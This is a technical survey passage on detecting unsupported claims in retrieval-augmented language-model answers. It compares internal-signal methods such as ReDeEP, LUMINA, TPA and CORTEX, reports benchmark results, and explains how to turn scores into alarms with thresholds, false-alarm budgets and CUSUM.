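The external-context score covers one attention head $h$ in layer $l$. ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their final-layer vectors to get $\mathbf{e}$. The score is the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{e}$ and the current token's final-layer vector $\mathbf{x}_t$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

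$$\mathcal{E}_t^{l,h} = \frac{\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert}$$

The parametric-knowledge score covers the feed-forward network in layer $l$. ReDeEP applies the logit lens before and after the network and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical:

$$\mathcal{P}_t^{l} = \text{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}}^{l} \,\Vert\, q_{\text{after}}^{l}\right)$$

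The hallucination score rises with the contribution of stored knowledge and falls with the use of the source:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \alpha\sum_{l\in F}\mathcal{P}_t^{l} \;-\; \beta\sum_{(l,h)\in A}\mathcal{E}_t^{l,h}$$

$F$ is a chosen set of feed-forward networks, $A$ is a chosen set of copying heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. With one network, one head, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a token with $\mathcal{P} = 0.3$ and $\mathcal{E} = 0.6$ scores 0. If $\mathcal{P}$ rises to 0.5 and $\mathcal{E}$ falls to 0.2, the score rises to 0.4. A response's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

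In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher external-context scores on sound responses than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also scrambled the attention of copying heads and amplified the chosen feed-forward networks tenfold. Both changes made sound responses less probable than the same changes to comparable heads and networks did. These components therefore matter for writing supported text, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause ordinary hallucinations.

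A second version of ReDeEP splits the source and the response into chunks. It pairs each response chunk with the source chunk that received the most attention, and a separate embedding model compares their meanings. On RAGTruth, this version had an AUROC of 0.746 for Llama2-7B, 0.824 for Llama2-13B and 0.729 for Llama3-8B. On Dolly (AC), a much smaller dataset with accurate sources, the figures were 0.795, 0.842 and 0.735.

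The external-context score accounts for most of the method's performance. In the token version on RAGTruth, that score alone came within 0.02 of the full method for all three models. The choice of components varied a great deal. For Llama3-8B, the token version used three heads and 30 feed-forward networks on RAGTruth, but only one of each on Dolly. Thirty networks is nearly every layer in that model, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a few late layers supply the stored knowledge.

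*LUMINA* (September 2025) avoids choosing heads and layers. It runs the model on the same response twice, once with the real source and once with an unrelated document, and compares the next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$. The context gap looks only at the token that the model wrote, while this comparison covers the 100 most likely candidates and takes their similarity into account. With the default settings, the source score is equivalent to

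$$\mathcal{E}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \sum_v \left(P(v) - Q(v)\right)\hat{\mathbf{e}}_v \Big\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_v$ is the vector for token $v$, scaled to length 1. Suppose the model gives "apixaban" a probability of 0.9 and "warfarin" 0.1 with the record, but 0.3 and 0.7 with an unrelated document. If the two words' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.07. If the similarity were 0.1, the score would be 0.32. Ignoring harmless changes of wording is useful, but the same feature could hide a switch between two similar drugs or doses.

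For stored knowledge, LUMINA measures how late the model settles on its most likely token:

$$\mathcal{I}_t = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1 - \min\left\{p_l/p_L,\,1\right\}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $p_L$ is the token's final probability, $p_l$ is its logit-lens probability at layer $l$, and $H_l$ is the entropy at that layer. In a five-layer model with a final probability of 0.8, intermediate probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give a numerator of 4. If the probability stayed at 0 until the last layer, the numerator would be 10. The method then scales $\mathcal{I}_t$ down if the model wrote a less likely token than its top choice. The hallucination score adds $\mathcal{I}_t$ and subtracts $\mathcal{E}_t$, with equal weight on each.

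Late settling could also reflect a hard inference from the source. *LUMINA* tests its interpretation of the scores by checking, for example, that the source score is higher with documents than without them and that the stored-knowledge score is higher without them. Four such predictions held in all four models. However, the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a small average difference statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that the scores are right for an individual token.

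### Dividing a token's probability among seven origins

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, argue that the contest between source and stored knowledge leaves out other influences. Their method divides the probability of each token among seven origins:

- the question
- the source
- the answer so far
- the most recent token
- the feed-forward networks
- the initial embedding, the vector that a token has before the first layer
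- the final normalisation, which rescales the vector just before the output

TPA uses a version of the logit lens to read the token's probability before and after each component, and attributes the change to that component. Suppose the probability in a one-layer model is 0.01 at the start, 0.31 after attention, 0.51 after the feed-forward network and 0.60 after the final normalisation. The contributions are then 0.01, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09, which add up to the final probability of 0.60. TPA then splits the attention contribution according to where the heads attended. If a single head put 70% of its weight on the source, the source would receive 0.21 of the 0.30.

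The total is exact, but the split among attention heads is approximate. TPA weights each head by the exponential of its effect on the token's logit. These weights are always positive, so if attention as a whole raises the token's probability, even a head that lowered the token's logit is credited with part of the increase.

A large feed-forward contribution is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name or a number. TPA therefore averages the seven contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and numerals, which gives 126 numbers per response. An ensemble of decision-tree classifiers is trained on labelled responses to detect hallucination from these numbers. On RAGTruth, averaging by part of speech raised F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, by 0.018 to 0.046 compared with averaging over all tokens.

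The patterns differ between models, so an operator would have to train a new classifier for each one. A large contribution from the final normalisation to numerals was a sign of hallucination in Llama2-7B but of sound text in Llama2-13B. For Llama3-8B, the most useful feature was the source's contribution to prepositions, while for Llama2 models its contribution to nouns mattered more.

TPA is also slow. Extracting the features took about 20 seconds per response because memory limits forced Lu and colleagues to process tokens one by one. They say a parallel version would give the same values. Even a parallel version couldn't give a warning partway through a response, because the classifier needs averages over the whole response.

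### Finding the unsupported words

CORTEX, the method by Furumai and colleagues (June 2026), scores each token instead of the whole response. It runs an open model over the finished answer with and without the source and subtracts the final-layer vectors:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{with}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{without}}$$

To allow for evidence that the answer already contains, CORTEX subtracts the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by the attention $a_{ij}$ that token $i$ gives to token $j$:

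$$\mathbf{c}_i = \Delta\mathbf{h}_i - \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}_j$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the record changes "apixaban" in sentence 2 by 2.0. A later reference to the drug changes by only 0.3 but gives 0.8 of its attention to that earlier word, so its residual is 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3. An invented word also changes by 0.3 but gives 0.8 of its attention to a word that changed by only 0.2, so its residual is 0.3 − 0.16 = 0.14. A small neural network receives both $\Delta\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{c}_i$ and can learn to tell these cases apart.

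Furumai and colleagues trained and tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. Its token-level AUROC was 0.928 when the answers were processed with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.937 with Qwen3-8B and 0.924 with Mistral 7B. A trained probe that used only the activations computed with the source present reached about 0.88, and surprisal was slightly worse than chance at 0.47. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, CORTEX scored 0.82 to 0.84. HalluRAG's labels are less precise than RAGTruth's because they mark every token in an unsupported sentence.

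These results include a smoothing step that assumes neighbouring tokens usually have the same label. Smoothing needs the whole answer, so it can't run while the model is writing. In a test with Qwen, the parts that can run token by token had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.937 after smoothing. Their average precision, which is more sensitive to false alarms when unsupported tokens are rare, was 0.534, compared with 0.594 after smoothing. Also removing the allowance for earlier tokens lowered average precision to 0.473.

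### What each method costs

| Method | What it reads | Extra work | Earliest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Attention weights | A linear classifier | During generation |
| ReDeEP | Attention and activations | 0.72 to 1.17 seconds per response | During generation |
| LUMINA | Activations and output probabilities | A second run; 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per response in total | During generation |
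| TPA | Attention and activations | About 20 seconds per response | After the response |
| CORTEX | Attention and final-layer activations | A second run and a small neural network | During generation, without smoothing |

The times for ReDeEP and LUMINA come from the *LUMINA* paper. The LUMINA method was faster despite its second run because ReDeEP has to keep the attention weights for every layer and apply the logit lens twice per layer.

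LUMINA and CORTEX can also use an open model to process text that a different model generated, but this has the same limitation as using a separate scorer for the context gap.

### Which results are comparable

ReDeEP, LUMINA and TPA all score whole responses on RAGTruth, so their results come closest to being comparable. The entropy in this table is length-normalised.

| AUROC on RAGTruth responses | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
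|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, as tested in *LUMINA* | 0.696 | 0.768 | 0.707 | 0.761 |
| ReDeEP, as tested in *LUMINA* | 0.727 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| LUMINA | 0.765 | 0.857 | 0.745 | 0.769 |
| TPA | 0.787 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 0.910 |

The first three rows come from the same set of experiments. LUMINA beat ReDeEP on three of the four models, and on Mistral-7B neither was much better than entropy. Focus, another uncertainty method, beat both of them on that model with a score of 0.780.

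TPA has higher figures, but it also has an advantage, because its classifier trains on labelled RAGTruth responses from the model it will be tested on. ReDeEP uses labels only to choose components and weights, and LUMINA doesn't train on them. Lu and colleagues also used a different test procedure for Llama3-8B, cross-validation, because they had no separate training set for that model.

CORTEX's token-level scores and Bouke's sentence-level results for the context gap don't belong in this table. CORTEX can also score an answer by its highest-scoring token, which gave AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91, but those figures cover only question answering.

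In their results for Dolly, Lu and colleagues mistakenly list the Pearson correlations that Sun and colleagues reported for ReDeEP as its AUROC, giving 0.514 for Llama2-7B and 0.365 for Llama3-8B. ReDeEP's actual AUROC was higher than TPA's on both Llama2 models (0.795 against 0.713 and 0.842 against 0.816) but lower on Llama3-8B (0.735 against 0.761).

LUMINA did best on HalluRAG, with AUROCs of 0.915 for Llama2-7B, 0.917 for Llama2-13B and 0.990 for Mistral-7B. ReDeEP scored 0.677, 0.765 and 0.787 on the same models. Entropy nearly matched LUMINA on Llama2-7B (0.910) but scored only 0.783 on Llama2-13B. The reported precision and recall imply that each test set had about 79 answers, with 20, 12 and 10 hallucinations respectively, so a few answers could change these figures considerably.

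ReDeEP's results also vary between studies. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, tested it on Mistral-7B and found AUROCs of 0.54 for RAGTruth's questions, 0.47 for its summaries and 0.45 for SQuAD. These scores are close to chance, while *LUMINA*'s test of ReDeEP on RAGTruth as a whole found 0.762. One reason could be the choice of attention heads, since ReDeEP's original release identified copying heads only for Llama models.

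Another possible reason is that *LUMINA*'s test pools three kinds of task. If models hallucinate more often in some tasks than in others, a score can do well partly because it varies with the task. LUMINA's scores do differ by task; its stored-knowledge score, for example, is higher when a model describes a business from structured data than when it summarises news. *LUMINA* recommends evaluating each task separately for a related reason.

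### Influence without support

All these methods measure some form of influence, but a source can influence a claim without supporting it, and vice versa. Suppose a model wrote that Mr Lee takes 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily, when the record lists 5 mg. Its attention heads might attend to the line with the dose, and replacing the record with an unrelated document would change the probabilities sharply. The number would look well grounded even though it contradicts the record. Sentence 1, which the context gap missed, could pass these checks for the same reason.

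This happens in practice, since Llama2-7B usually attended to the right passage when it hallucinated. An error analysis of LUMINA also supports this. GPT-5 classified 50 hallucinated responses that the method had missed and attributed 64% of them to mostly grounded summaries. Their high average source scores concealed the statements that contradicted the documents. Scoring each token separately would reduce the averaging problem, but a misread number could still have a high source score.

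CORTEX allows for indirect grounding through earlier tokens, which can carry an error forward. If the model has already written that Mr Lee has atrial fibrillation, a later sentence about his irregular heartbeat draws on text that the record influenced. The later sentence may then look indirectly grounded, although the record supports neither statement.

Conversely, a supported statement may need stored knowledge, as sentence 4 does, and a method that treats the use of stored knowledge as a warning sign could wrongly flag it. Poor sources also cause false alarms. Of 50 sound responses that LUMINA wrongly flagged, GPT-5 attributed 24% to vague or irrelevant documents, which left the answering model to say it couldn't answer or fill in details from memory. ReDeEP, LUMINA and TPA all assume that the source is accurate and relevant.

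It is also uncertain whether the stored-knowledge scores measure recall. Sun and colleagues looked at sound responses to questions that the model could also answer without the source, and found that the feed-forward networks contributed less to these than to hallucinated responses. If the scores mainly measured recall, we might expect them to be high when the model knows the answer. They may instead reflect how much the model revises its prediction in the later layers, whatever the reason.

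Training on labels can correct for some of this, because annotators mark whether the source supports a statement rather than whether the source influenced the model. TPA and CORTEX can learn any internal pattern that accompanies unsupported text, but like other trained probes, they can also learn patterns unrelated to the source.

### A baseline that knows only the position

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, show how much of an internal signal can come from such a pattern. They studied models that describe images, where the image is the anchor and the error is mentioning an object that isn't in it. Six models captioned 5,000 photographs, and the researchers compared two surprise signals and five internal methods with a baseline that used only the position of the object's name in the caption. The baseline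 assigned a higher risk to later words because invented objects tend to be more common late in a caption.

SVAR adds up the attention to the image, and PAS adds up the attention to the caption's earlier words. GLSim and Contextual Lens compare a word's vector with vectors for parts of the image, and Internal Confidence measures how well the image vectors alone predict that word.

| AUROC | Average of six models | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Gemma-4-E4B |
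|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.654 |
| Entropy | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.673 |
| Contextual Lens | 0.732 | 0.823 | 0.539 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.762 | 0.748 | 0.698 |
| GLSim | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.802 |
| PAS | 0.812 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| SVAR | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.762 |
| **Position only** | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.722 |
| **Position divided by caption length** | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.727 |

On average, the best internal method beat position alone by only 0.016. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by caption length beat every method, but a runtime monitor couldn't use it because the length isn't known until the caption ends. On Gemma, GLSim beat position by 0.08, so internal signals can add some information.

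A similar score doesn't prove that a method relies on position. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object's name, which moved it earlier in the caption, and recalculated its risk. They then replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones, which removed the same information but kept the name late in the caption. Comparing the two changes showed that position accounted for about 20% of the fall in risk for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. When position was no longer a good predictor, the methods that depended on it fell to nearly chance.

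SVAR is the closest of these to Lookback Lens, since both use attention to the anchor. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so as the text gets longer, they are spread over more tokens, which can leave less for the image or source. Lookback Lens compares averages per token, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

Chen and colleagues didn't test answers written from documents, so their percentages don't apply to ReDeEP, LUMINA, TPA or CORTEX, but the main comparisons for those four methods don't include a position baseline. This matters most for CORTEX, because its token-level scores would benefit if unsupported words tend to come late in RAGTruth's answers.

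## Turning scores into an alarm

An alarm is a yes-or-no decision, so the designer of a monitor has to combine its surprise and groundedness scores into one rule and set a threshold.

### Two thresholds

The simplest rule for detecting confident but unanchored output sets a threshold for each signal. In this example, a sentence triggers the alarm if its mean surprisal is below 1.0 nat and its context gap is below 0.5 nats.

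| Sentence in Mr Lee's summary | Mean surprisal | Context gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The patient has atrial fibrillation." | 0.6 | 1.8 | No |
| 2. "He takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily." | 0.3 | 1.2 | No |
| 3. "He has no known drug allergies." | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 4. "Anticoagulation began in early spring." | 1.8 | 1.1 | No |

The gap alone would give the same result. Requiring low surprisal as well can only remove alarms, so the rule still misses sentence 1. But the surprisal requirement does distinguish two kinds of unsupported sentence. When the gap is small, high surprisal suggests a guess, which repeated sampling might expose, while low surprisal suggests a stock phrase that the model would probably repeat every time.

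A sentence that meets both conditions must also have a surprisal below 1.5 nats without the record, because the gap is the difference between the two surprisals. The rule therefore flags sentences that are probable with or without the source. These include common knowledge that the source supports, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

A monitor could instead raise an alarm when surprisal is above 1.0 or the gap is below 0.5. That rule would catch uncertain errors as well as confident ones, but it would also flag sentence 4.

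### Discounting surprise when the model copies

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) multiplies a surprise signal by a groundedness signal. The groundedness signal comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If the record contains "apixaban 5 mg" and the model has just written "apixaban", an induction head attends to the "5" in the record and makes that token more probable. A head with nothing to copy tends to put most of its attention on one uninformative token, such as a bracket. The sink rate is the highest average attention that the response gives to any single position, so a high sink rate suggests that the head has nothing to copy.

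For long answers, the risk score is the lowest sink rate among the chosen heads multiplied by the highest entropy at any token:

$$\text{risk} = \min_i(\text{sink rate}_i) \times \max_t(H_t)$$

Suppose two answers both have a peak entropy of 2.0 nats, but the copied answer has a sink rate of 0.2 and the other has a sink rate of 0.9. Their scores are 0.4 and 1.8, so the method treats the copied answer as safer. But a confidently invented answer with a peak entropy of 0.1 nats and a sink rate of 0.9 scores only 0.09. Multiplication reduces false alarms on grounded text, but it can't raise the score of an unsupported statement with low entropy.

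The method exists because grounded answers can have unexpectedly high entropy. Kuleshova and colleagues found that induction heads lower entropy overall but also activate "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which flatten the output distribution much as a higher temperature would. Disabling the induction heads reduced the activity of these neurons, and disabling the neurons reduced entropy.

On RAGTruth's questions, the product had AUROCs of 0.72 for Llama-2-7B and 0.73 for Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for peak entropy alone. On summaries, the gain ranged from 0 to 0.08. On CoQA's short answers, a version that uses averages was within 0.01 of mean entropy for five of six models. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

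Kuleshova and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each signal on CoQA. When entropy indicated an error but the sink rate indicated copying, entropy was right only 8.1% of the time for Qwen3-8B. The opposite disagreement, low entropy with inactive induction heads, corresponds to confident but unanchored output and made up 8% to 10% of answers in the two models shown.

### A logistic score

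A logistic score uses the same formula as a probe, with the two signals as inputs:

$$P(\text{unsupported}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 s + w_2 g)}}$$

Here $s$ is the mean surprisal and $g$ is the context gap. Logistic regression finds the constant $b$ and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ from labelled sentences. With $b = 1.0$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = -2.0$, the four sentences in Mr Lee's summary score 0.09, 0.22, 0.67 and 0.43, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only sentence 3.

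Unlike two separate thresholds, the regression lets one signal partly offset the other. The positive weight on surprisal raises the score of sentence 4, even though the record supports that sentence. It also gives a confident invention a lower score than an uncertain one with the same gap. If most errors in the training examples are uncertain ones, the regression will learn a large positive weight on surprisal, and the alarm will be more sensitive to errors that are already easy to catch.

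Combining these two signals has helped only modestly so far. Bouke's trained combination, which also used length and the leave-one-out measures, beat the context gap alone by less than 0.03 in AUROC on RAGTruth.

*HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got a larger gain by combining surprise with activations. For each short answer, its detector takes the average log-probability, the average entropy and the activations at one layer for up to 50 tokens. A small network summarises each input separately and learns how much weight to give each summary for a particular answer. The model that wrote the answers also labelled them for training. Three human annotators labelled a separate test set, which had 284 answers after ambiguous ones were removed.

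| Signal | AUROC against human labels |
|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.598 |
| Entropy | 0.737 |
| Logistic score on the same inputs as HaluNet | 0.835 |
| HaluNet | 0.874 |

A logistic score already achieved most of the gain over entropy. In a separate test, versions that used activations consistently outperformed those that used only log-probability and entropy. None of the inputs directly measures groundedness, because Tong and colleagues did not compare the model's behaviour with and without a source. The activations may contain some information about groundedness, but the results don't show how much.

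### A recurrent network over tokens

A logistic score rates each sentence or token separately, but unsupported tokens tend to come in runs, so evidence about one token helps classify its neighbours. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that the token after an unsupported one was also unsupported 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a supported one.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion* describes each word with 33 numbers:

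- **Text (20):** These include whether the word and short phrases around it appear in the source, how many recent words are new, and where the word is in the response.
- **Entailment (7):** These include an entailment model's scores for the sentence and how the scores change from one sentence to the next.
- **Surprise (6):** These include surprisal and entropy according to TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters.

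A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes these numbers in order. It is a small neural network that carries forward a summary of earlier words and learns what to keep in it. The main version uses two GRUs, one running forwards and the other backwards. HALT also uses a recurrent network, but it takes only output probabilities as input and produces one result per response, while Itkin's detector scores every word.

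| Detector on RAGTruth | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy from TinyLlama | 0.551 |
| Whether the word appears in the source | 0.597 |
| Best single entailment feature | 0.641 |
| Logistic regression on all 33 features | 0.730 |
| Neural network that scores each word separately | 0.765 |
| Two-way GRU, with the words in random order | 0.791 |
| Forward GRU | 0.802 |
| Two-way GRU | 0.840 |

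Combining the features raised AUROC by 0.089 over the best single feature, and the two-way GRU added another 0.110. Just under half of the GRU's gain came from word order, as the result for shuffled words shows.

The forward GRU is the closest to a runtime monitor, but even its score is optimistic because it uses features that aren't available when the model has just written a word. Some entailment features need the complete sentence, and one text feature is the word's position as a fraction of the finished response's length.

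Removing both entailment and surprise lowered the two-way GRU's AUROC only from 0.845 to 0.832 in a single training run. Itkin attributes about 0.01 to each. Groundedness may still matter, because the text features already include overlap with the source. They also include position, which was nearly as good as internal signals at finding invented objects in Chen and colleagues' image captions. Itkin reports neither a position-only baseline nor a version without the text features, so it isn't clear how well entailment and surprise would do without those features.

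Adding lookback ratios, which are computed from attention, improved detection further. On responses from RAGTruth's open models, the 33 features alone had an AUROC of 0.819, and adding lookback ratios from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it to 0.866. The same kind of GRU reached 0.838 with lookback ratios alone.

The surprise features may also be weak because TinyLlama did not write the responses. Itkin compared supported and unsupported words in answers to the same question. The entropy of the two groups of words differed by 0.295 on average when the answers came from different models, but by only 0.090 when they came from the same model. Some of the apparent signal therefore came from differences in writing style between models.

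### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

The same threshold can give very different false-alarm rates. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to mark errors in mathematical solutions, using a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The table shows the percentage of tokens in correct solutions that their smallest and largest detectors flagged.

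| Detector size | Math-500 | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 5.2% | 9.9% | 10.7% | 6.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

A false-alarm budget starts from the rate instead. It is the highest rate of alarms on sound output that a deployment will accept. An operator can turn it into a threshold as follows:

1. Choose the rate and the unit, for example 2% of sound sentences.
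2. Collect output typical of the deployment and have reviewers confirm, say, 1,000 sound sentences.
3. Score these sentences and set the threshold so that 20 of them trigger the alarm.
4. Keep that threshold fixed and measure on separate examples how many unsupported sentences it catches.

The threshold is only an estimate. With 1,000 sentences, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%. A lower target rate requires more examples, since a rate of 0.1% would leave only one sentence in 1,000 above the threshold.

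The unit matters at least as much as the rate. If each sound token has an independent 1% chance of triggering the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 120-token response is

$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 0.70$$

Keeping the false alarm rate to 1% per response would require a rate of about 0.008% per token. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes this point about RAGTruth, where responses average around 120 tokens. In practice, neighbouring scores are not independent, and in that study's recurrent detector their correlation on sound text was 0.94. False alarms would then cluster in fewer responses, and the share of responses with at least one would be lower than the 70% expected if scores were independent.

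### How many flags are right

Because unsupported sentences are usually rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its false-alarm rate is reasonable. Suppose 5% of sentences are unsupported, and a detector catches 60% of those but also flags 15% of supported sentences. Out of 1,000 sentences, it catches 30 of the 50 unsupported ones and flags about 142 of the 950 supported ones. Only 30 of its roughly 172 flags, or about 17%, are correct.

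The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sentences that are unsupported, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For half of the flags to be right with the same catch rate, the detector could flag at most 3.2% of sound sentences.

A precision of 17% may still be acceptable for a canary whose flags trigger a more demanding check. That check would run on 172 sentences instead of 1,000, although it would not be run on the 20 unsupported sentences that the canary missed. The same precision would not be acceptable if every flag interrupted a clinician.

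Itkin's fusion detector had similar precision. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 65% of unsupported words, but only 16% of the words it flagged were unsupported. Despite its AUROC of 0.84, it raised about five false flags for every correct one.

HaluNet's results show the same effect across datasets. In the human-labelled test set, 47% of answers were wrong, and 96.5% of the fifth that HaluNet ranked riskiest were wrong. On SQuAD questions with the passage supplied, only 17.1% of Llama3-8B's answers and 8.6% of Qwen3-14B's were wrong, according to the automatic judge. Tong and colleagues' figures imply that about 49% of the riskiest fifth were wrong for Llama3-8B and about 25% for Qwen3-14B. A perfect ranking would have reached only 86% and 43%, because there were too few errors to fill a fifth of the answers.

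### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A threshold on single tokens ignores weak evidence that persists over several tokens. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control that adds this evidence up. Each token contributes an increment $Y_t$, which is positive if the token looks unsupported and negative if it looks sound. The running sum never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Y_t)$$

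The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 3 and an unsupported passage begins at token 3. That first unsupported token is called the onset.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increment | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

The alarm comes at token 5, so the detection delay is two tokens. No single increment reaches 3. A sum without the reset would be only 2.7 at token 5, because it would still include the negative values from before the onset. After a long stretch of sound text, such a sum could be so low that an unsupported passage would end before the sum reached 3.

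The ideal increment is the natural logarithm of how much more common a reading is in unsupported text than in sound text. A reading three times as common in unsupported text adds 1.1, and one twice as common in sound text subtracts 0.7. In practice nobody knows these ratios exactly, so Itkin uses the log-odds from a trained detector and subtracts the midpoint between their averages for sound and unsupported tokens.

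CUSUM works best when a signal stays high throughout the unsupported passage, which entropy usually doesn't. Snel and Oh found that entropy is informative at the first unsupported token but hardly at all at later ones. With increments of 1.5, −0.2 and −0.3, the CUSUM would be 1.5, 1.3 and 1.0, and would never reach an alarm threshold of 3. A threshold on single tokens suits this pattern better.

Snel and Oh also grouped supported text by position in the same way, to check whether any stretch of text would show a similar drop after its first token. They concluded that the pattern, which appeared in all four models, is specific to unsupported phrases. However, they treated all types of unsupported content alike and did not build a working detector. Their results also give no reason to expect the first token of a stock phrase such as "He has no known drug allergies" to stand out.

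### The shortest possible delay

Statisticians have studied how quickly any detector can notice a change without raising too many false alarms. Itkin applies a result that Gary Lorden published in 1971. If $\gamma$ is the average number of sound tokens between false alarms, the average delay is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the readings for unsupported and sound tokens, which measures how much evidence an unsupported token provides on average. Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5 nats for the same 33 features. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 sound tokens requires $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, of evidence, so the minimum delay is $4.6/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

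This figure depends on several assumptions:

- **Independent readings.** The calculation treats each token as fresh evidence, but many of the features are averages over overlapping windows. The real minimum is therefore probably longer.
- **A simple model of the features.** The estimate of $D$ assumes that each feature follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the others. A method without that assumption gave 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens.
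- **Rare false alarms.** The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare, and one per 100 tokens is not very rare.
- **One dataset and one change.** All the estimates come from RAGTruth, and the analysis covers only the first unsupported passage in each response.

### Delays in practice

Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, of which 943 contained unsupported text. Each detector's threshold allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 supported tokens.

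| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Forward GRU, threshold on each token | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Forward GRU with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The two GRU detectors were the fastest on the onsets they caught, but each caught less than a third of all onsets. According to the paper's abstract, this was true of every detector, but its results give 40% for the decision trees. The average delay is misleading by itself, because a detector that catches only the easiest cases can look fast. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay until the end of the response, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

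A false-alarm budget of one per 100 tokens is loose for a reader, although Itkin describes it as tight. A sound response of 120 tokens would trigger 1.2 false alarms on average. The loose budget may also explain some of the misses, because an alarm that goes off before the onset counts as a miss. The GRU with CUSUM caught 19% of onsets when allowed one false alarm per 50 tokens, 24% at one per 100, and 32% at one per 200. A stricter budget would normally lower the catch rate, so the rise suggests that early false alarms were turning many possible catches into misses.

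The delays would probably be longer in live use. The detectors used the same 33 features as *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, including sentence-level entailment scores and relative position. A live monitor would have to wait for the end of a sentence to calculate its entailment score, and could only estimate relative position.

Most of the improvement over the linear detector came from scoring individual tokens better. The fastest detector raised the alarm 19.3 tokens sooner than the slowest. Replacing the linear score with decision trees accounted for 12.9 of those tokens, and adding CUSUM accounted for 4.5. Replacing the trees with a GRU accounted for the other 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

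### Why detectors are slower than the minimum

The fastest detector still took about nine times the theoretical minimum. Itkin traces much of this to how poorly the score separates the two kinds of token. If $m$ is half the distance between the average scores of unsupported and sound tokens, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation among sound tokens, the evidence that the score provides per token is approximately

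$$I = \frac{2m^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

For the GRU, $m$ is 0.82 and $\sigma_0$ is 1.25, which gives 0.86 nats. The measured value was 0.78, less than a quarter of the 3.5 nats estimated for the features. At 0.78 nats per token, gathering 4.6 nats should take 5.9 tokens, but the detector took 11.5. The formula ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring scores, but the standard correction for it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, far too long. Itkin's explanation is that both predictions apply to long-run behaviour, while the detector catches an onset within the roughly 22 tokens over which its scores stay correlated.

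Multiplying every score by the same number scales $m$ and $\sigma_0$ equally, so $I$ stays the same. Recalibrating a detector's probabilities this way therefore doesn't speed up its alarm. A more flexible recalibration raised $I$ by only 12%. Adding a feature that compared each sentence with five resampled responses didn't shorten the delay either, even though the feature contained new information.

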